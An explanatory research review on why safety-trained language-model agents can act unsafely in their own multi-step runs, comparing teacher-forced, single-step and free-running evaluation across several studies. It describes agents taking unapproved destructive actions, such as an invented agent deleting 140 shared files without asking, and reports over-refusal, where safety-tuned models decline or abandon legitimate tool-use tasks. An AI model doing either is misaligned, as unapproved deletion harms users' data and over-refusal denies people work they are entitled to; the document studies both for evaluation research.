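# Why agents trained on safe demonstrations can act unsafely in their own multi-step runs

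## Safe demonstrations, scoring and rollouts

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as searching a folder, running a command or sending an email, and other software carries them out. Because such actions can destroy files or leak data, developers often fine-tune the model (train it further) on records of safe tool use, so that it learns to check, ask or refuse where a careless agent would go ahead. These records mostly show what to do in runs that have gone well so far. In use, the agent has to continue from its own earlier actions, including any mistakes. It may therefore choose the safe next action when a tester gives it a history without mistakes, but still act unsafely in a run of its own. This possibility follows from how the training works, but there is little direct evidence of how often it happens in safety-trained agents. Much of the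 related research measures whether agents finish their tasks, not whether they do so safely.

### The agent loop

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the basic cycle as it works in Codex, OpenAI's software agent. The user's request goes into a prompt along with instructions and a list of tools. The model returns either a final message or a request for a tool call. If it requests a call, the surrounding program executes it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again, and so on until the model produces a message for the user instead of another call. Each old prompt is an exact prefix of the next one, so a mistake at step 2 is normally still in the prompt at step 10. (Very long runs are an exception. When the prompt passes a length threshold, Codex replaces it with a shorter version.)

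In symbols, let $x$ be the request, $a_t$ the agent's action at step $t$ and $o_t$ the result that comes back. The history before step $t$ is

$$h_t = (x, a_1, o_1, \ldots, a_{t-1}, o_{t-1}).$$

The policy is the rule, here a trained model, that gives the probability of each next action for a given history, written $\pi(a_t \mid h_t)$. The trajectory is the full record of one run, including the request, the actions and the results. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training coding agents, defines the agent's "state" as this observable history. Changing one action therefore changes both the action and the result recorded in the next state.

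In this invented example, a user asks an agent to clear old files from a shared folder. The middle column of the table shows a demonstration the agent learned from, and the right-hand column shows one of the agent's own runs.

| Step | Demonstration | The agent's own run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search for files unchanged for 365 days; 12 files come back | Search for files unchanged for 36 days; 140 files come back |
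| 2 | Look up the owners; nine files belong to the user, three to a colleague | Delete all 140 files |
| 3 | Ask the user whether to delete the nine; the answer is yes | |
| 4 | Delete the nine | |

The mistake at step 1 is one missing digit. The search itself does no harm, and the listing of 140 files includes no warning that anything is wrong. The harm comes one step later, when the agent skips both the ownership check and the question. The right-hand column is a free-running rollout, which is a run in which the software executes each action and that action becomes part of the history for the next one. Drift is the movement of such a rollout away from the states that the demonstrations cover. Here, the rollout moves from short listings of stale files to a long listing of files in current use.

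### How developers make safe demonstrations

Curated demonstrations are safe trajectories that developers use as training examples. Developers can filter runs by discarding the unsafe ones, or correct a run by replacing the unsafe step and rewriting what follows.

A filter needs a rule for what makes a run unsafe. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Kang, Yin and colleagues (2026) train agents that operate a desktop computer by mouse and keyboard. They plant hazards such as phishing pages and deceptive pop-ups in ordinary tasks, and a run counts as unsafe if it triggers even one. They check the machine after every step. Checking only the final state would miss an agent that triggers a hazard and then undoes its effects. An unsafe run gets zero reward, even if the agent completes the task. Any other run is rewarded with its task-completion score, between 0 and 1, so giving up on a solvable task gets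 little reward. The training data combine ordinary task runs, runs that avoid a hazard and continue the task, and refusals of harmful requests. The *AgentAlign* (2025) dataset also combines refusals with completed runs of benign requests.

The all-or-nothing label is a sensible way to judge a run, but using it to filter training data can discard useful examples. A filter that removes the right-hand column of the table may remove the only record of the 140-file listing. A safety filter would still keep a run in which someone mistyped the number, noticed the odd listing and searched again. But such runs will be rare, because a careful person or a stronger model seldom makes the slips that a weaker agent makes later. Filtering on task success can remove more of these runs. Li and colleagues, for example, used software test results to select which of the teacher model's runs to keep for their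 standard fine-tuning baseline.

Correcting an unsafe run keeps more of it for training. *SafeAgent* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts from a case similar to the shared folder, in which a user asks for help cleaning up the system and the agent runs a command that wipes the disk. In its method, an agent acts in a simulated environment while a second model judges each action. The run stops at the first unsafe action, and the history up to that point becomes a "risk scenario". A third model criticises the action, and the agent tries again until the judge passes an action or the attempts run out. Each training example pairs the history with the safe action. *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026) builds similar pairs from complete runs of the base agent, where the safe action is one that ends a harmful task.

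In the shared folder example, this kind of correction would work better than filtering. It would keep the 140-file listing and replace the deletion with a question to the user, which is what the agent needs to learn. But it can do this only if the agent that generated the data made the same mistake. The record also ends with the question, so it doesn't show what the agent should do after the user answers, or once some files have already been deleted.

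Anyone who wants the rest of the run has to generate it again, because the old results were responses to an action that is no longer in the run. For executable tasks, Yin, Li and Wang (2026) do this in *On-Policy Self-Evolution via Failure Trajectories for Agentic Safety Alignment* by resetting the environment to its initial state, executing the repaired trajectory and scoring it again. The repaired run should then be clean from start to finish. The training prompt includes the failed run, but as a case to repair, not as the agent's own past in a live task. They also observe that expert-written demonstrations rarely cover an agent's own failures.

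*Training LLM-Based Agents with Synthetic Self-Reflected Trajectories and Partial Masking* (2025), which focuses on task performance, is a partial exception. It leaves the failed step in the record, adds a teacher model's reflection and correction, and keeps only runs that go on to succeed, so the agent does learn from some states that follow a mistake. But because the teacher judges each action as it happens, the data probably contains few errors that go unnoticed for several steps, which are the kind the shared-folder agent has to handle.

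### The training loss

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is further training that raises the probability of the demonstrated actions, given the demonstrated history. Control and robotics researchers know the same procedure as behaviour cloning, learning a policy by supervised imitation of demonstrations. With stars for everything that comes from the demonstration, and $\theta$ for the model's adjustable parameters, the loss for one demonstration of $T$ steps is

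$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(a^*_t \mid h^*_t), \qquad h^*_t = (x, a^*_1, o^*_1, \ldots, a^*_{t-1}, o^*_{t-1}).$$

Training lowers the sum of this quantity over all demonstrations. An action is a string of tokens (word fragments), so each term is a sum of negative log-probabilities, one per token, each conditional on the history and on the demonstrated tokens before it in the action. Kang and colleagues turn every decision step into one training example and apply the loss only to the action's tokens, using the screenshots and earlier actions as context.

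The history $h^*_t$ contains none of the agent's own actions. Suppose the model gives "365" a probability of 0.95 at step 1 and "36" the remaining 0.05. The loss at that step is $-\ln 0.95$, about 0.05, and training will push the 0.95 a little higher. At step 2 the history contains "365" and the twelve files regardless of what the model would have typed, so no term in the loss depends on what the policy does after "36". If the agent behaves well after "36", it does so by generalising from other examples or from its earlier training. It may well generalise, since a model that has learned to ask before deleting twelve files might ask before deleting 140.

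Li and colleagues describe the problem as covariate shift, which means that the distribution of inputs differs between training and use, here because of the agent's own actions. Data are on-policy if they come from histories the current agent produced, and off-policy otherwise. A teacher's demonstrations are therefore off-policy, and so is a run the agent recorded before fine-tuning changed it. Under particular assumptions, the worst-case imitation error grows with the square of the number of steps.

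Self-conditioning is narrower than covariate shift. It is a model's tendency to make more errors when its history contains its own earlier errors. Covariate shift could lead the shared-folder agent to make a mistake even if a colleague had typed the wrong number, because no demonstration had a listing like that one. With self-conditioning, the agent's own careless search would make a careless deletion more likely.

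### Scoring one agent by three methods

Teacher-forced scoring scores the action the model predicts at each step of a demonstration, always taking the history from the demonstration. The SFT loss on held-out demonstrations is one such score. On the shared-folder task, the agent may type "36" at step 1, which counts as a mismatch but is safe. The tester then restores the demonstrated search and its twelve files. From there the agent checks the owners, asks, and deletes the nine files, so its safety score is four out of four.

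Single-step scoring evaluates one action from one fixed history, without continuing the run. In *AURA-Eval*, Shang, Androna and colleagues (2026) cut recorded tool-use runs where the risk first appears or just before the risky action, and have a model write the next thought and action. A panel of three language models then judges the result. They tested 20 models on 1,249 such items, and they note that the method measures the next decision, not how decisions compound over a full rollout. The labels are also noisy. When people checked 84 of the safety judgements, a five-model version of the panel agreed with them on 66. In the shared folder example, a tester might cut the demonstration after the ownership check, and the agent would pass by asking the user. Single-step scoring would probably have caught the fault if the tester had chosen the 140-file listing instead. The weakness is in the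 choice of history, and a tester who works from demonstrations has no particular reason to choose that one.

Repeating such a test is not the same as running a rollout. Zhou and colleagues describe their measure, sec@k, as the share of scenarios in which an agent takes k consecutive actions safely, but their formula counts k repetitions of the same scenario. By that measure, their training raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 24% to 68% at k = 5 on 50 scenarios adapted from an existing benchmark. The model became much more reliable at acting safely at a given point, but this result does not show whether it stays safe in later steps.

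Free-running scoring evaluates the agent on runs in which it takes its own actions. In *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents*, for instance, Sun, Liu and Weng (2026) execute the agent's tool calls, return the results, and have a judge read the full trajectory for harmful actions. Suppose the shared-folder agent deletes without asking 80% of the time once it has the long listing. It mistypes the search in 5% of runs, so about 4% of its rollouts end in an unapproved deletion ($0.05 \times 0.8$), even though it scores perfectly on the demonstrated histories. A tester who stopped after twenty rollouts would have a 44% chance of seeing no failure.

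These scores mean little without a check for over-refusal, which is declining or abandoning legitimate tasks that could be done safely. An agent can avoid deleting the wrong file, for example, by refusing to touch the shared folder at all. Shang and colleagues therefore build paired scenarios, one in which the agent can safely do what the user asked and one in which it cannot. They found that safety-tuned models refused more often than other open-weight models when a safe route existed. Demonstrated refusals can cause over-refusal even without training. When Sun and colleagues put twenty examples of refusals into Llama-3.1-8B's context, the share of ordinary tasks it wrongly refused rose from zero to 14.8%.

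### What a clean case must show

To show that an agent learned safe behaviour from demonstrations and lost it by drifting in its own runs, a study needs four things:

1. Developers trained the agent on curated safe demonstrations. An agent without such training may act unsafely in long runs simply because it never learned the safe behaviour.
2. The trained agent has a good safety score on demonstrated histories, whether teacher-forced or single-step.
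3. The same model has a worse safety score in free-running rollouts, on comparable tasks and by the same standard of what counts as unsafe.
4. There is evidence that drift caused the difference.

A gain like the one Zhou and colleagues measured largely establishes the first two but leaves open the third, which is the hardest because an agent can score worse in rollouts without any drift. A second agent might have a 1% chance of an unsafe action at every step, regardless of its history. Over four steps, about 4% of its runs would contain an unsafe action ($1 - 0.99^4$). The agent that mistypes its search has the same rate, so rollout scores alone couldn't distinguish the two.

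A tester could separate the two explanations, drift and a constant fault, by changing the history while keeping the model and the request fixed. The tester could restore "365" and the twelve-file listing in the failed run, then let the agent continue. The tester could also insert the mistyped search and its 140 files into a demonstration that had gone well, and let the agent continue from there. If unapproved deletions become common with the long listing and rare with the short one, the altered history is causing them. If they stay near 1% a step with either listing, the cause is a constant fault rather than drift, and longer runs give it more opportunities to occur.

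## Why step-by-step scores can miss unsafe behaviour

The shared-folder agent acts safely on every demonstrated history, yet about 4% of its own runs end in an unapproved deletion. The figures differ because the first is averaged over demonstrated histories and the second over histories the agent produces itself. Much of the evidence on this difference comes from experiments with agents that operate websites and phones, where researchers call teacher-forced scoring "offline" evaluation and free-running scoring "online" evaluation. These experiments measure task completion, not safety.

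### What each score averages over

Let $d_{\text{demo}}$ be the distribution of histories in the demonstrations. A teacher-forced match score is

$$M(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{h^* \sim d_{\text{demo}}}\left[\pi(a^* \mid h^*)\right],$$

which is the average probability that the policy gives to the demonstrated action $a^*$ after a demonstrated history $h^*$. In a rollout, the probability of a whole trajectory $\tau$ is

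$$p_\pi(\tau) = p(x)\prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(a_t \mid h_t)\; p(o_t \mid h_t, a_t),$$

where the last factor is the chance that the environment returns the result $o_t$. The rollout score $J(\pi)$ is the total probability of all trajectories that complete the task. For safety, it is the total probability of all trajectories without an unsafe action.

In $M$, the policy affects only the scored action, while in $J$ it also affects the histories. Having a judge rate each action's safety, instead of checking whether it matches the demonstrator's action, would give credit for safe actions that the demonstrator didn't take, but the score would still average over the demonstrator's histories.

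### How a better match can hide worse behaviour

A match score can mislead even when the agent has no opportunity to drift. *GUI-Libra* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to train web and phone agents, gives an example with a single state and three possible actions: the demonstrated action, a valid alternative, and an invalid action that causes failure. The table below applies the example's probabilities to the shared-folder task, at the point where the agent has found twelve files and looked up the owners.

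| Action | Earlier policy | Later policy |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the user about the nine files (demonstrated) | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Move the user's nine files to a recoverable bin (safe, but not demonstrated) | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Delete all twelve files (unsafe) | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| **Match with the demonstration** | **0.2** | **0.4** |
| **Chance of acting safely** | **0.9** | **0.5** |

The match score doubles from 0.2 to 0.4, while the chance of acting safely falls from 0.9 to 0.5. The probability of using the recoverable bin falls by 0.6, the probability of asking the question rises by 0.2, and the probability of deletion rises by 0.4. The match score counts only the question, so it improves even though deletion becomes more likely. The SFT loss at this step also improves, from about 1.6 to 0.9, and it does not distinguish between deletion and using the bin.

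This problem shrinks as the agent matches the demonstrations more closely. If the agent gives the demonstrated action a probability of 0.95, unsafe actions in that state have a combined probability of at most 0.05. But many web agents match the demonstration on only a third to a half of steps. A safety judge would also catch the problem, because the share of actions it flags as unsafe would rise from 10% to 50%.

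### States that the demonstrations barely cover

A judge doesn't help with states that the tester never presents. Yang and colleagues argue that concentrating on the one demonstrated action can raise an agent's match score but remove the alternatives it would need to recover from a mistake. In a long task, a small early mistake can then take the agent to states that the demonstrations cover poorly, where it has not learned to correct itself. These states have little or no weight in $M$, so $M$ can rise while $J$ falls.

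They also derive a bound that shows when a good offline score does guarantee success:

$$J(\pi) \;\ge\; 1 - H \cdot C(\pi) \cdot \left(1 - M(\pi) - \bar\eta_\pi\right).$$

Here $H$ is the maximum number of steps, and $\bar\eta_\pi$ is the average probability that the agent takes a valid action the demonstrator didn't take. The bracket is therefore the average chance of an invalid action in demonstrated states. $C(\pi)$ measures how far the agent's states differ from the demonstrated ones. It is the largest ratio of the agent's chance of being in a state at a given step to that state's share of the demonstrations.

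A failed run must contain at least one invalid action, so the chance of failure is at most the sum of the chances of an invalid action at each step. Each of these chances is at most $C(\pi)$ times the average chance of an invalid action in demonstrated states. Adding them up over all $H$ steps gives the bound.

The same argument works for safety, with "unsafe" in place of "invalid". If $\bar u_\pi$ is the average chance of an unsafe action on demonstrated histories, then

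$$P(\text{unsafe run}) \;\le\; H \cdot C(\pi) \cdot \bar u_\pi.$$

Both bounds assume that the agent never reaches a state absent from the demonstrations. For the shared-folder agent, $\bar u_\pi$ is zero, so the bound would put the rate of unsafe runs at zero too. The actual rate is 4% because the agent reaches the listing of 140 files, which appears in no demonstration.

Language-model agents often break the assumption that the demonstrations cover every history they reach, since even a new request or file name makes a history new. Whether that matters depends on how well the agent generalises, which the bound doesn't address. Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee is weak. In a ten-step task, each history belongs to a single step, and each step accounts for only a tenth of the demonstrated histories. If the whole history counts as the state, $C$ is therefore at least 10, even for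 an agent that follows the demonstrations exactly. A 1% chance of an unsafe action then gives a bound of $10 \times 10 \times 0.01 = 1$, which rules nothing out. The bound is therefore more useful for identifying what an offline score omits than for predicting how often an agent will fail.

### Offline and online results for real agents

Offline scores do correlate with performance in rollouts. Yang and colleagues compared the two at checkpoints during the training of their 3- and 7-billion-parameter models. The offline test used recorded Android tasks, and the online test used AndroidWorld, a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks on an emulated phone. The correlation was 0.76 overall, 0.89 for models trained with a penalty for moving too far from their starting policy, and 0.63 for models trained without it. This fits their theory, in which the penalty limits both drift and how much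 probability can move away from the demonstrated action. But a correlation across checkpoints mostly shows that better agents tend to do better on both tests.

Step-by-step scores can also greatly understate how much a change harms an agent's full runs. When Yang and colleagues prompted one fine-tuned model to act without first writing out its reasoning, its success on AndroidWorld's phone tasks fell from 13.0% to 8.7%, or from about 15 tasks to 10 out of 115. Its accuracy on recorded phone tasks with similarly high-level instructions fell much less, from 44.5% to 42.7%. On recorded web tasks, its accuracy rose from 32.0% to 37.1%, so the two scores can move in opposite directions when they come from different domains.

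An earlier study found that prediction scores and task success can diverge within a single benchmark. In *Fine-Tuning Web Agents* (2024), Caccia, Thakkar and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on successful runs by two larger models. They tested it on MiniWoB, a set of small artificial web pages, and WorkArena, a set of office tasks such as filling in forms on a business platform. They tracked task success and a modified likelihood, which measures how well the agent predicts the larger models' trajectories. On new versions of WorkArena tasks from the training data, the learning rate that gave the worst predictions produced the best agent. On tasks absent from the training data, all the learning rates reached similar likelihoods, but one of the resulting models lost most of its ability to do tasks on either benchmark.

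Caccia and colleagues attribute the decline to off-policy training data and to the loss of reasoning ability during fine-tuning. The runs they examined better support the second explanation. One model performed best after 5,120 training samples, but after 10,240 it completed only one task and had almost stopped writing out its reasoning. Whenever the task was to change the current user, it began by clicking an element that appeared only as a formatting example in its prompt. Drift can't explain a wrong first action, because the agent hasn't yet changed its history. Drift may have contributed to later errors, but the experiment doesn't separate the two causes.

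### SeeAct's results in both directions

In *GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded*, Zheng, Gou and colleagues (2024) tested a web agent called SeeAct both offline, on saved copies of web pages, and online, on live websites. SeeAct is built on GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can read screenshots. They compared it with text-only GPT-4 and with FLAN-T5-XL, a smaller model fine-tuned on recorded human demonstrations. In the online tests, the agents attempted 90 tasks while a person watched and decided whether each task had succeeded. The researchers noticed that the agents could generate harmful actions, so a person also checked every action before the browser executed it.

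| System | Correct steps, offline (range over three test sets) | Whole task, offline, no errors | Whole task, offline, one error allowed | Whole task, online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN-T5-XL, fine-tuned | 39–54% | 4.4% | 24.4% | 8.9% |
| GPT-4 | 27–32% | 1.1% | 12.2% | 13.3% |
| SeeAct with GPT-4V | 32–40% | 3.3% | 12.2% | 37.8% |
| SeeAct, with a person locating the element it describes | 62–65% | 13.3% | 27.8% | 51.1% |

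The fine-tuned model chose more correct steps than GPT-4 and SeeAct on all three test sets, but it completed only 8 tasks online, compared with 12 for GPT-4 and 34 for SeeAct. The gap with GPT-4 could easily be chance, but the larger gap with SeeAct is more convincing. It isn't clear how much of it is due to imitation, since the models also differ in size and in whether they can see the page.

Yang and colleagues' later results include a much smaller reversal of the same kind. Their 8-billion-parameter model, trained on demonstrations and then with reinforcement learning, got 50.5% of steps right on recorded web tasks. GPT-5, paired with a second model that locates elements on the screen, got 47.0%. On 300 tasks on live websites, their model's success rate averaged 28.0% and the GPT-5 system's averaged 29.7%, according to two AI judges. The gap is about five tasks, so the two systems performed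 about equally on the live sites.

In SeeAct's tests, however, all four systems completed more tasks online than under strict offline scoring, which fails a task as soon as one step differs from the recording. There are often several ways to complete a web task, and the recording contains only one of them. Zheng and colleagues conclude that strict offline scoring probably underestimates whole-task success. When offline scoring allows one error, three of the systems still do better online, but the fine-tuned model completes 24.4% of tasks offline and only 8.9% online. A likely reason is that the offline test restores the correct page after an error, whereas on a live website the agent has to continue from wherever the error left it.

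A safety test that requires agents to follow a reference path would have the same problem. It would fail a shared-folder agent that asked the user first and looked up the owners afterwards, even if the agent deleted nothing without approval. Such a test could understate an agent's safety by rejecting harmless alternatives, and overstate it by leaving out the states that the agent's own mistakes lead to. These errors can cancel out, so similar offline and online totals don't prove that the offline test measures the right thing.

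### Semi-online evaluation

Qu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation*, propose a compromise that puts some of the agent's own output into the history without running the task. For each step of a recorded phone task, their method works as follows:

1. The model receives the recorded screenshot and the history so far, and produces its reasoning and an action.
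2. The evaluation program compares the action with the recorded one.
3. If they match exactly, the program adds the model's own action and reasoning to the history. If they don't, it adds the recorded step instead.
4. The program moves to the next recorded screenshot in either case.

An agent that keeps matching the recording therefore builds a history of its own actions and reasoning, much as it would in a real run. Across six models, step accuracy under this method correlated more strongly with AndroidWorld success than ordinary offline accuracy did. Six models is a small sample, and Qu and colleagues say the method approximates online evaluation but can't replace it.

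Semi-online evaluation still assumes that the agent stays on the recorded path. If the shared-folder agent types "36", the program restores the demonstrated search, just as teacher forcing would, so the agent never sees the result of its mistake. But the method could catch a different fault, such as an agent that types "365" correctly but writes in its reasoning that it will delete everything the search finds. Semi-online evaluation would keep that reasoning in the history instead of discarding it as ordinary teacher forcing would, so the tester could see whether it leads to an unsafe deletion at the next step.

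### Planning a task and carrying it out

An agent can also do worse in its own runs for reasons unrelated to demonstrations. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., 2026) compares writing a plan with carrying one out. It uses 50 planning tasks written in ordinary language, ten of them impossible. Each task has a hidden formal model that determines which actions are allowed and whether the goal has been reached. Four language models were tested with six prompting strategies and three agent designs, for a total of 1,800 runs.

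In this study, "offline" means that the model reads the task and either submits a complete plan or declares the task impossible. Unlike in teacher forcing, it isn't given a demonstrated history. Online, the agent acts one step at a time, using some tools to inspect the current state and others to change it. An action that the rules don't allow ends the run immediately, which the researchers intend as a safety requirement. A forbidden action also makes an offline plan invalid, so this rule doesn't by itself put the online agent at a disadvantage.

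The best configuration solved 78% of the solvable tasks offline but only 40% online, and every model did worse online. Given enough steps, acting online should never be harder than planning offline, because an agent could read the task description, write the same plan it would have submitted offline, and then execute it. The step limit allowed this, and even left enough calls to inspect the state before each action of a shortest plan. The researchers therefore attribute the shortfall to the agents, not the environment. The agents changed the state far more often than they inspected it, and most failed runs ended with a forbidden action.

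The experiment did not test safety training or fine-tuning on demonstrations. At least one of the models, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, was also old by October 2026, so the success rates may not apply to current agents. But the agents failed more often when acting step by step even though the researchers had not trained them on any demonstrations. If a safety-trained agent behaves worse in rollouts, the cause could therefore be a general weakness in acting step by step. The worse behaviour alone would not show that the agent had drifted away from its safe demonstrations.

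## Reported cases of safety lost during rollouts

None of the studies below shows a safety-trained agent that acts safely on demonstrated histories but becomes unsafe by drifting away from them in its own runs. The closest case is a small language model that handled harmful requests less safely after working through a few ordinary tasks. Another possible case comes from simulated street navigation. However, simulated robots that imitated only safe runs usually stayed safe in their own, which is evidence against the idea that agents lose safety this way.

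### A safety-tuned model later in a session

Sun and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, an open-weight model with four billion parameters, on the 18,749 examples of refusals and benign tool use in the AgentAlign dataset.

They tested the result on their own benchmark, SODA (Safety Over Depth for Agents), which measures how safety changes during a session. SODA has 16 simulated environments, such as a bank account, an email manager and a file system, each with three to eight tools. It includes 400 harmful requests, such as one to destroy backup files before a compliance audit. Before each one, the agent works through a set number of ordinary tasks in the same environment, such as listing files or checking a balance. This number, called the "depth", ranges from zero to twenty. The environment tracks the effects of the agent's tool calls, and Claude Opus 4.6 judges whether the agent took a harmful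 action or meant to.

Sun and colleagues tested seven models without extra safety training, giving them the same harmful requests at different points in a session. Any change in the safety rate must therefore come from what happened earlier in the session. All seven models were safer after twenty ordinary tasks than at the start, by 9 to 52 percentage points, a difference the paper calls the cold-start safety gap. The model tuned on AgentAlign became less safe over the session.

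| Test | Model | No earlier tasks | After 5 | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SODA, safe | Untuned | 44.1% | 57.6% | 67.5% | 72.5% |
| | Tuned | 91.4% | 82.4% | 85.8% | 86.2% |
| AgentHarm, safe | Untuned | 60.8% | 67.0% | 75.0% | 81.2% |
| | Tuned | 100% | 96.6% | 98.3% | 98.3% |
| Agent-SafetyBench, safe | Untuned | 49.1% | 52.0% | 55.2% | 57.2% |
| | Tuned | 64.5% | 60.2% | 63.0% | 62.3% |
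| BFCL multi-turn, correct | Untuned | 64.0% | 68.5% | 64.5% | 65.5% |
| | Tuned | 17.0% | 17.5% | 18.5% | 14.0% |

AgentHarm has 176 openly harmful tool-use tasks, and Agent-SafetyBench has 2,000 tasks whose harms are often less obvious. BFCL measures competence at ordinary multi-step tool use.

The tuned model lost some of its safety but remained safer than the untuned one at every depth in the table. On SODA, its score fell nine points over the first five tasks, or about 36 of the 400 requests. Repeated runs in the main SODA experiments usually differed by about a point, so a fall of that size is unlikely to be chance. The fall on AgentHarm was much smaller, at six tasks out of 176. The tuned model's lead on SODA shrank from 47.3 points at the start to 13.7 after twenty tasks, mostly because the untuned model's score rose. The tuned model's score ended only 5.2 points below where it began.

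Safety dropped early and then recovered slightly as the history grew, which also doesn't look much like accumulating error. If each task added mistakes that made the next unsafe action more likely, safety should have kept falling. But longer histories made the untuned model safer, so something else in the history could have offset a growing error.

### What the longer history contains

An explanation based on drift works only if the tuned model produced its own histories. It very probably did, because in SODA's standard procedure the tested agent completes the ordinary tasks itself, and Sun and colleagues say they used the same benchmarks for the tuned model. However, they don't explicitly say whose responses the histories contained.

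Each extra task in a session adds a user request as well as the agent's own actions, and the request would be there however well the agent behaved. Sun and colleagues separated the effects of the two in the untuned models by replacing either the requests or the agent's responses. The table gives Qwen3-4B's results after twenty tasks, along with its accuracy on API-Bank, a second test of ordinary tool use, where they tried the same replacements for responses. Without any earlier tasks, its safety rate was about 44% and its API-Bank accuracy about 85%.

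| Requests in the history | Responses in the history | Safe on SODA | Correct on API-Bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | The agent's own | 72.5% | 82.4% |
| Real | Agreeable stock sentences | 71.2% | 66.9% |
| Real | Unrelated text | 85.2% | 62.3% |
| Real | Empty | 72.5% | 74.6% |
| Unrelated text | The agent's own | 59.7% | – |
| Empty | The agent's own | 56.7% | – |
| Unrelated text | Unrelated text | 37.8% | – |
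| Empty | Empty | 36.1% | – |

When the history contained real requests, the model was exactly as safe with empty responses as with its own. Without the requests, its own responses raised the safety rate from 36.1% to 56.7%. Averaged over all seven models, adding the requests to an empty history improved safety by 17 points, while adding the responses improved it by 8. Sun and colleagues hypothesize that a run of ordinary tasks puts the model into the role of a careful agent.

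The results with these replacements cover only models without the AgentAlign training, and the tuned model may respond differently. But they make it risky to attribute a change in safety with depth to the agent's own behaviour. Each AgentAlign example pairs one instruction with one response, so a harmful request that follows five unrelated tasks probably looks unlike most of the training data. That difference could make the tuned model less safe even if it had completed all five tasks perfectly, in which case the cause would be the user's requests rather than drift.

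### A history of failed tasks

The tuned model also became much worse at using tools. Its score on BFCL's multi-turn tasks fell from 64% to 17%, and its API-Bank accuracy fell from 85.6% to 64.8%. Sun and colleagues conclude that it learned to refuse or avoid tool calls. AgentAlign's developers had reported little loss of usefulness, but they measured usefulness on AgentHarm's benign tasks, which Sun and colleagues consider less demanding.

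SODA's ordinary tasks are probably easier than BFCL's, but a model that calls tools this rarely very likely refused or failed some of them. Its history before the harmful request would have contained abandoned tasks and missing tool calls, while the untuned model's history contained mostly completed work. Depth therefore reflects a different history for each model, so comparing their trends doesn't isolate the effect of safety training on later behaviour.

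It is unclear whether the failures raise or lower the safety rate. In the table above, replacing the responses with unrelated text raised the safety rate to 85.2% while tool accuracy dropped by more than 20 points. A model with a history of unfinished tasks in its context may call fewer tools and so do less harm. If the tuned model's failures had this effect, they would have hidden part of its decline in safety. But replacing the responses with agreeable stock sentences reduced tool accuracy almost as much and left the safety rate about the same. In another experiment, putting twenty demonstrated refusals in the context of a larger model, Qwen3-30B, cut its safety rate on AgentHarm from 63% to 22%.

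The loss of competence also casts some doubt on the tuned model's starting score, because an agent that rarely calls tools will pass most tests of harmful tool use without recognising that anything is wrong.

A fairly small experiment could largely explain why the tuned model's safety rate fell from about 91% to about 82%. A tester could have the untuned Qwen3-4B complete the five ordinary tasks, then give that history to the tuned model along with the harmful request. If the safety rate returned to about 91%, the tuned model's own responses would have caused the fall. If it stayed near 82%, the cause would be the requests or the length of the session. The tester would also need to check the tuned model for over-refusal.

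### A cloned policy in simulated streets

In *RT-SAFE*, Xu, Ren and colleagues (2026) trained agents to navigate a simulated city without hitting pedestrians, vehicles or obstacles. At each step, the model receives camera images and a text description of the route, then chooses one of 16 actions (moves, turns or waits) rather than calling tools. The simulation keeps running while the model decides, and the researchers fixed this delay at three seconds for this experiment.

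The demonstrations came from a hand-designed planner that made as much progress as it could while avoiding collisions. It used information that the trained agents didn't have, including the pedestrians' exact velocities. Xu and colleagues trained a model based on Qwen3.5-4B to predict the planner's action at each step, using 105 recorded runs with 4,632 steps in total.

They compared this cloned policy with offline reinforcement learning (RL), which also learns from recorded runs but uses rewards. The RL policy estimates the total future reward of each action and picks the action with the highest estimate. It earned one point per metre of progress, and lost ten for each collision while moving and five for each collision while deciding. The first RL policy learned from the planner's runs alone. The researchers then let that policy navigate the training maps, added 120 of its runs, including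 failures, to the data, and trained a new policy from the same starting point. They tested every policy on 16 tasks from two unfamiliar maps, with two versions of each task.

| Policy | Training runs | Reached the destination | Collisions per 100 m | Metres of progress per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted model | None | 25.0% | 17.8 | 0.62 |
| Cloned, always taking the likeliest action | Planner | 34.4% | 13.3 | 0.90 |
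| Cloned, sampling its actions | Planner | 87.5% | 6.7 | 2.08 |
| Offline RL | Planner | 78.1% | 3.7 | 3.25 |
| Offline RL | Planner and earlier RL policy | 87.5% | 2.0 | 2.94 |

The cloned policy that sampled its actions reached the destination in 28 of 32 runs, which tied for the best success rate. But it had 3.4 times as many collisions per 100 metres as the final RL policy, a difference that the success rate alone would not have shown.

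The final RL policy differed in both training method and data, so that comparison can't show which one mattered. The RL policy trained only on the planner's runs helps separate the two. Changing only the method lowered the collision rate from 6.7 to 3.7, and then adding the policy's runs to the data lowered it to 2.0. Each change removed a little under half of the remaining collisions.

Only the second reduction bears on drift. Xu and colleagues suggest that the added runs showed the learner situations the planner rarely visited, as an explanation based on drift would predict. But the added runs also roughly doubled the data. Training on another 120 planner runs instead would have shown how much of the gain came from quantity. The experiment also doesn't show how the extra runs would have affected a cloned policy, which would have copied the failures too.

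Some of the difference in collisions may come from how long the policies spent standing in the street. At 2.08 metres per step, the cloned policy needed about 48 decisions to cover 100 metres and spent 144 seconds waiting while it made them. The final RL policy needed about 34 decisions and waited 102 seconds. When Xu and colleagues tested eight general-purpose models on the hardest version of the same streets, the models averaged 3.3 collisions per run if the simulation paused while they decided and 40.7 if it didn't. About 84% of the collisions in the runs without pauses happened while the models were deciding. The extra waiting can't account for the whole gap, though, because the cloned policy also had 4.3 times as many collisions as the final RL policy while moving, compared with 2.9 times as many while deciding.

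A more basic problem is that the comparison omits the planner's own collision rate on the same routes, so we can't tell how much safety the cloned policy lost. The results for complete runs also don't show how well the policy chose actions on the planner's own histories. Even there, it may have imitated some of the planner's choices poorly, because it couldn't see all the information the planner used.

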